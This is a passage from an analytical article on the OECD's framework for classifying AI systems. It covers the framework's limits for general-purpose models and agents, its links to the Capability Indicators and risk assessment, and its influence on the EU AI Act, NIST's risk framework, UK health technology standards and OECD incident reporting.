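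- It marks the identifiability of personal data as not applicable, but describes the training data as text and code from the internet, which contains plenty of personal information.
- It says that human-encoded knowledge augments what the model learned from data, although it also classifies the model as purely statistical.

The profile also has no place to record that language models can state false things fluently, which is one of their best-known problems. Data quality covers what goes into the model, and the evaluation criterion, which the OECD answered with "to be determined", covers whether methods exist for checking the output.

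#### Measuring generality

The OECD defines generality as a system's ability to perform several tasks, including ones it was not initially trained for. It suggests that three criteria together can indicate generality: the scale of the data, how the model is developed and maintained, and whether the system combines several tasks. This is plausible, since a model trained on a huge dataset and offered to many customers for different tasks is probably quite general.

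In the OECD's own examples, the three criteria hardly distinguish GPT-3, which can write about almost anything, from AlphaGo Zero, which only plays Go. The OECD describes GPT-3's data as "very large" and AlphaGo Zero's as "large or very large". It describes the development of both as "context-dependent" and says that both combine tasks. It also puts all three criteria in braces, so the information may be missing altogether.

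#### One model with thousands of uses

As the OECD acknowledges, the framework works best for one system in one setting. If thousands of companies build on the same model, they need thousands of profiles, most of which repeat the same facts about the model's data and training. These companies may know little about how the model was developed, and the developer may not know about all these uses.

The best reply is that much of the risk still depends on context. An invented fact does little harm in a short story but could injure a patient who relies on it for medical advice. A profile of the model alone would miss this difference. The criterion on model development and maintenance also helps, because it divides responsibility between the developer and its customers.

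This reply is right about harms that depend on use, but it doesn't address flaws that every application inherits. It would make sense for the developer to complete the Data and Input and AI Model dimensions once, and for each customer to add the rest. The OECD's distinction between the lab and the field already comes close to this. Customers would still need to update the technical answers if they retrained the model.

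#### Agents

The framework also fits AI agents poorly. Agents carry out a series of steps towards a goal, and those steps can have different levels of autonomy. An office agent might read emails freely, ask before sending one, and delete spam without asking. A single autonomy rating doesn't show which step is most likely to cause harm. No criterion covers which tools or accounts an agent can use. The OECD anticipated part of the problem in 2022, when it warned that networks of interacting AI systems would be hard to test and have unpredictable effects. But the criterion for systems that combine tasks covers little more than whether they do so.

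*Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven laws and policy documents, makes a related criticism of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains the AI Principles. It argues that such documents leave a safe harbour for the design decisions that determine whether an agent causes harm. This criticism is of the Recommendation, not the classification framework, but the framework's lack of a criterion on tools and accounts is an example of the same weakness.

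The OECD has since returned to the question of what agents are in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), which collects the features that existing definitions mention most often and matches them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. In a post about the paper, *What agentic AI is and does*, the OECD notes that agents are becoming more autonomous and that advances in AI are "stretching conceptual boundaries". An agreed definition would help regulators decide which systems count as agents, but they would still need criteria for telling harmless agents from dangerous ones.

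### The AI Capability Indicators

Another OECD project does not require choosing an application. The AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD released on 3 June 2025, compare AI with human abilities. More than 50 experts helped develop them over five years. Six of the nine scales cover mental and social abilities, such as creativity, memory and the use of language, and the other three cover vision, the handling of objects and robotics.

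Each scale has five levels, with full human equivalence at the top. In 2025, the OECD placed existing AI systems between levels 2 and 3, and newer models probably exceed parts of that rating. The OECD called the release a beta version and planned a full one after collecting feedback and setting up a procedure for updates.

The indicators compare AI with people to make progress easier to understand. According to the OECD, technical benchmark results are unclear to non-experts, and even researchers cannot easily tell what they imply for real tasks. The indicators suit general-purpose models better than the 2022 framework does, because a language ability can be rated without knowing who will use it. But they complement the framework and cannot replace it, because they describe only what AI can do and do not cover whom a particular system affects or whether those people can opt out.

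They could improve one of the framework's weaker criteria, displacement potential, on which 21% of survey respondents were unsure or gave no answer. In a 2026 paper, the OECD compared AI's level in the nine abilities with what different occupations require. AI came closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing. The analysis covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). Someone classifying a system could use these figures as a starting point, though they apply to whole occupations and not to the effects of one product.

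### From description to risk

A profile contains facts that bear on risk, but someone still has to weigh them. In its 2021 draft, the OECD tried to show how with a two-part method. The method was meant only to separate the lowest-risk systems from all others, which would then need a closer look.

Some answers were "showstoppers", any one of which ruled out the lowest risk level. Performing a critical function was a showstopper, as was posing direct and immediate risks to life, liberty, a fair trial, free expression, free elections, health or housing. Other answers raised or lowered a cumulative score. For example, an effect on workers pointed towards higher risk, while using anonymised data pointed towards lower risk. Policy makers would decide how to weight the answers and what score still counted as low risk.

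High autonomy was not a showstopper, so AlphaGo Zero would not trigger one, which seems right. Surprisingly, discrimination and privacy violations were not showstoppers either. A hiring program that discriminated against women could have stayed in the lowest level if its other answers kept the score down. The group acknowledged that criteria may depend on one another, so adding them up can count the same danger twice.

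The OECD also claimed in the draft that the framework could support a basic risk assessment "without requiring additional input". It dropped this claim in the final 2022 report, writing instead that the information could be useful for assessing risk when combined with information on governance and on measures to reduce risk. This is more realistic, because a profile contains neither.

The final report keeps three typical criteria from the draft for setting a risk level: scale, scope and optionality. Scale is how serious and how probable the harm would be. Scope is how widely the system is applied, such as the number of people affected.

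The framework covers scale, scope and optionality unevenly. Optionality is one of its criteria, and breadth of deployment gives a rough idea of scope. Scale is the main gap, because the human rights checklist does not cover how severe or how likely an effect is.

The expert group planned to fill this gap in its next phase, which the OECD expected to produce "an actionable AI system risk methodology". The group would examine which criteria to include and how to combine them, then try them on systems with clearly different levels of risk. Where possible, it would also calibrate them against evidence from a planned global tracker of AI incidents. Incident records are a sensible source because they can show how serious the harm from a type of system has been. They are less useful for estimating how likely that harm is, unless someone also counts the systems that caused no incidents.

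## Influence on the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and incident reporting

The framework most clearly influenced the OECD's own later work on AI incidents. NIST also adapted one of the framework's diagrams and credited the OECD. The EU AI Act shares several features with the framework, but the dates suggest that the EU influenced the OECD on some of them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, almost six weeks before the OECD opened its consultation on the draft framework and ten months before it published the final version. The Act does not cite the framework. In a box on risk, the framework cites the Act and lists the Commission's four levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) as one way to group AI systems, alongside schemes from academics and expert panels.

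The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, requires disclosure for systems such as chatbots, and leaves most others alone. Developers determine a system's level largely by checking lists of uses. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, so a bank's credit scorer has to meet the detailed requirements. The OECD framework would give the same system a profile but no risk level.

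The closest resemblance is in Article 7, which sets out what the Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk list. Some of these factors were in the 2021 proposal, and legislators added others during negotiations:

| Factor in Article 7 | In the 2021 proposal | Closest criterion in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| How widely people use the system | Yes | Breadth of deployment |
| Whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome | Yes | Optionality and redress |
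| How easily someone can reverse the outcome | Yes | Optionality and redress |
| Whether those affected are vulnerable or have less power | Yes | Affected stakeholders |
| How intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect | Yes | None for intensity; breadth of deployment for numbers |
| Harm the system has already caused | Yes | None |
| Nature and amount of data | No | Several in Data and Input |
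| Autonomy and the possibility of human override | No | Action autonomy |

The ability to opt out is the most distinctive of these factors. The OECD calls it "optionality" or "dependence", and Article 7 likewise refers to people who are "dependent" on an outcome. But the Commission had included this factor before the OECD published its draft. The Commission and the OECD may both have drawn on earlier work. The OECD takes the related term "switchability" from a 2020 publication by the AI Ethics Impact Group. Sebastian Hallensleben, whose association, VDE, had a leading role in that group, helped draft the OECD framework.

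The factors on data and autonomy resemble the framework, but that alone is weak evidence of influence, since both were common concerns in AI policy long before 2022. Influence is still possible in principle, because legislators added these factors later.

The Commission officials in the expert group are more likely to have influenced the OECD's work than the original proposal for the AI Act. The four from DG Connect probably joined after their department had written the proposal. They could still have brought ideas from the framework into the later negotiations, but nothing in the Act's text shows that they did.

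One passage in the framework probably comes from the Commission. A note on which techniques count as AI includes a list of knowledge-driven approaches, among them knowledge representation, inductive programming, knowledge bases, inference and deductive engines, symbolic reasoning and expert systems. Annex I of the Commission's proposal has the same items in the same order. The OECD does not credit the Commission, and both may have used an earlier text, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. EU legislators later removed the annex.

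The Act also has rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and, for the most powerful ones, assess and reduce systemic risks. This puts some duties on the developer of a model that thousands of companies use, a case the framework handles poorly. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the general-purpose rules since August 2025, but an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

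### The definition of an AI system

The OECD had much more influence on the Act's definition of an AI system, but through its 2019 Recommendation, not the classification framework. Governments revised the Recommendation in November 2023. Under both the revised definition and Article 3(1) of the Act, an AI system is machine-based, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual environments.

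The two texts differ mainly in how they treat autonomy. Article 3(1) describes a system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 definition. In a post explaining the revision, the OECD wrote that it changed this wording because readers might think a single system's autonomy varies over time, but the EU kept the original wording. The Act also says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so software that never changes once in use can still count as AI.

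The OECD said it updated its AI definition partly to align with the EU and Japan. At the time, Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the new wording was expected to be included in the EU AI Act.

However, much of the wording had already appeared in EU drafts. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed "content" among AI systems' outputs. The member states' version of December 2022 described systems that infer how to achieve objectives, and the European Parliament's version of June 2023 included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The OECD combined these elements and added adaptiveness. EU negotiators then adopted most of the result.

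The classification framework appears to have had little influence on the revision itself. The OECD explains each change without mentioning the framework, and governments kept the word "decisions", which the expert group had dropped. Adaptiveness, however, resembles the framework's criterion on how a model evolves in the field.

The framework is easier to recognise in the explanatory memorandum that the OECD published in March 2024 to help people apply the definition. The memorandum's discussion of outputs covers much the same tasks as the framework, from recognition and forecasting to reasoning with knowledge structures.

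### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. *Audience* (2023), the chapter on who should use the guidance, contains evidence of the OECD's influence: a diagram of an AI system's dimensions and life cycle with the credit "Modified from OECD (2022)".

NIST made two main changes to the dimensions and life cycle:

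- It replaced Economic Context with the more general Application Context.
- It gave more prominence to testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which it wants organisations to carry out throughout a system's life.

The second change also affects who checks a model. The OECD assigns building and verifying a model to the same group, developers and modellers. NIST separates the people who build and use models from those who check them, and calls this a best practice. For a credit-scoring model, this would mean the team that trained it should not be the only one to judge whether it treats applicants fairly.

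People and Planet remains at the centre of the diagram. NIST treats the people in this dimension, such as advocacy groups, end users and affected communities, as a separate audience that informs the people who manage the risks. These groups can help an organisation understand a system's effects and decide where its limits should be.

NIST uses the OECD framework's dimensions to organise people and their tasks, whereas the OECD uses them to describe systems. NIST describes the framework, not quite accurately, as a way of classifying "AI lifecycle activities". It did not adopt the framework's 37 criteria, so an organisation can follow NIST's guidance without producing an OECD profile.

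NIST's descriptions of AI actors, the people and organisations with a role in a system's life, are related to the OECD's but much more detailed. *Appendix A* links the actors' tasks to phases in the adapted diagram. It includes system integrators in deployment and system operators in monitoring, both roles in the OECD framework, and adds auditors, compliance experts and human factors specialists. The separate figure listing these actors follows the diagram's life cycle, but only the diagram's caption credits the OECD.

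NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and an international technical standard, so the definition is not evidence that the classification framework influenced NIST.

Elham Tabassi led the development of NIST's framework while a member of the OECD expert group, and the OECD thanks her by name for her contributions. Her membership probably helps explain why NIST knew the OECD's work well, but NIST's citation of that work is stronger evidence of influence because it shows what NIST took.

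NIST is now revising the framework. Its website still has the 2023 edition, which includes the OECD diagram, along with a notice about the update. It is not yet clear whether the next edition will keep the diagram.

### Health technology in the United Kingdom

The OECD described two British health bodies as adapting its framework to sort technologies. One is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and technologies are worth paying for, and the other is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

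NICE had been looking for an AI classification tool before the OECD framework existed. Chalkidou, Erskine and colleagues searched the literature in late 2020 for *Classification of AI technologies* and found no systematic, comprehensive classification of AI. Two experts they consulted warned that technical categories might not be useful because many systems fall between them. The experts thought it more practical to sort systems by clinical risk and autonomy.

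NICE then commissioned researchers from Imperial College London, the University of Birmingham and the Alan Turing Institute to help design evidence standards for AI. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Unsworth, Sounderajah et al., 2022) reports that a literature review, a survey of experts and interviews identified the OECD framework as the most appropriate basis. This is direct evidence that NICE's project used the framework, but the choice was not fully independent, because the OECD thanks Viknesh Sounderajah of Imperial College for contributing to the framework.

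*Creating an evidence standards framework for artificial intelligence enabled digital health technologies* (Macdonald, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) lists the project's 13 standards without naming the OECD. The researchers developed them with 83 participants in two online rounds and a final meeting. Several standards cover the same topics as the OECD framework. Vendors must describe their training data, input data and outputs, and should define the system's level of autonomy in plain English. Other standards cover results for different patient groups, which a buyer needs to know but an OECD profile does not include.

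The OECD may also have drawn on the health researchers' ideas. One of the 13 standards requires a vendor and buyer to agree on a "post-deployment change management plan" for how an algorithm may change. The OECD's 2022 report lists a plan with almost the same name among the things that health technology standards might consider. The phrase is so specific to this field that it probably came from people working on the NICE project.

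The August 2022 update of NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) sorts technologies into three tiers by purpose and potential risk, rather than by the OECD's dimensions. Software that saves staff time is in the lowest tier, and software that diagnoses or treats a condition is in the highest. The groups in the highest tier follow a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. The OECD framework therefore probably had more effect on the questions NICE wants vendors to answer than on how NICE assigns technologies to tiers. NICE's standards are voluntary.

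The MHRA's use of the framework is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from the OECD, not the agency. British policy has also changed since 2022. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence*, an independent commission announced in September 2025 is advising the agency on new rules for AI in healthcare. NICE DSU's *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (2026) examines how assessment methods may need to change for newer systems.

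### From the incident tracker to a common report

The OECD intended its planned incident tracker and common reporting format to build on the classification framework. Members of the classification group discussed early definitions in workshops between July and October 2022. In January 2023, the OECD set up a separate expert group on incidents.

The tracker became the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents and hazards in news coverage, so it can follow events in many countries without waiting for companies to report them. But news coverage is uneven. A robotaxi crash is likely to make the news, while a credit-scoring system that wrongly refuses thousands of loans may go unnoticed.

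#### The 2024 definitions

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates incidents, which cause actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly do so. It is an incident if a bank's software unlawfully rejects loan applicants because of their ethnic origin, but a hazard if the bank discovers the flaw before using the software. Near misses also count as hazards. The most severe category is a disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

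Perset and Aranda base their definition of an incident partly on the "serious incident" in the EU's draft AI Act, and align their own definition of a serious incident with it. Both the EU and OECD versions cover harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property and the environment. The OECD broadened the legal part from EU law to any applicable law protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, and added harm to communities. For ordinary incidents, it also removed the requirement that harm be serious.

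The classification framework has a smaller part in this paper, where Perset and Aranda cite it for the stages of an AI system's life at which hazards can arise. The two groups overlap more in people, since all four of the incident group's co-chairs came from the classification group.

#### The 2025 reporting framework

The classification framework most directly affected the format for incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the classification framework, the Incidents Monitor, an OECD portal on product recalls, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the sources, and they chose the other 19 to fill gaps.

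They arranged the criteria under eight dimensions, five of which come from the classification framework:

| Dimension | Possible criteria | Kept | Mandatory | Answer list credited to the classification framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
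| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The seven mandatory criteria are the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The five answer lists credited to the classification framework cover affected stakeholders, business function, breadth of deployment, tasks, and autonomy.

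Perset and colleagues adjusted some of these lists. They made content generation a separate task, which suits systems such as GPT-3 better than the 2022 list did. They also ask for a system's maximum autonomy and whether several AI systems interacted. These questions help with agents, but an agent that deletes spam without asking would get the highest autonomy rating even if the harm came from an email that a person had approved.

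None of the 13 criteria under the classification framework's five dimensions is mandatory in incident reports. This makes reporting easier for outsiders, who may know that a system harmed someone but not how it works. The large cuts to the data and model criteria make sense for the same reason, since respondents in CSET's experiment had particular trouble with such questions. But a complete report can omit the industry, the people affected or the system's autonomy. The OECD wanted incident evidence to help test its risk criteria, and missing answers would make this harder. None of the 29 reporting criteria covers optionality, meaning whether people can opt out of a system's effects, although the OECD had named it as one of three typical criteria for judging risk.

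The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* lists the format as active and non-binding. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it and allow them to make more criteria mandatory. They also want the Incidents Monitor to accept reports from the public in this format and to label incidents from the news with the same criteria.

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious incidents under the AI Act, and said it was seeking alignment with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. This falls short of adopting the OECD's framework, and companies covered by the Act will have to follow the EU's reporting rules where the two differ.
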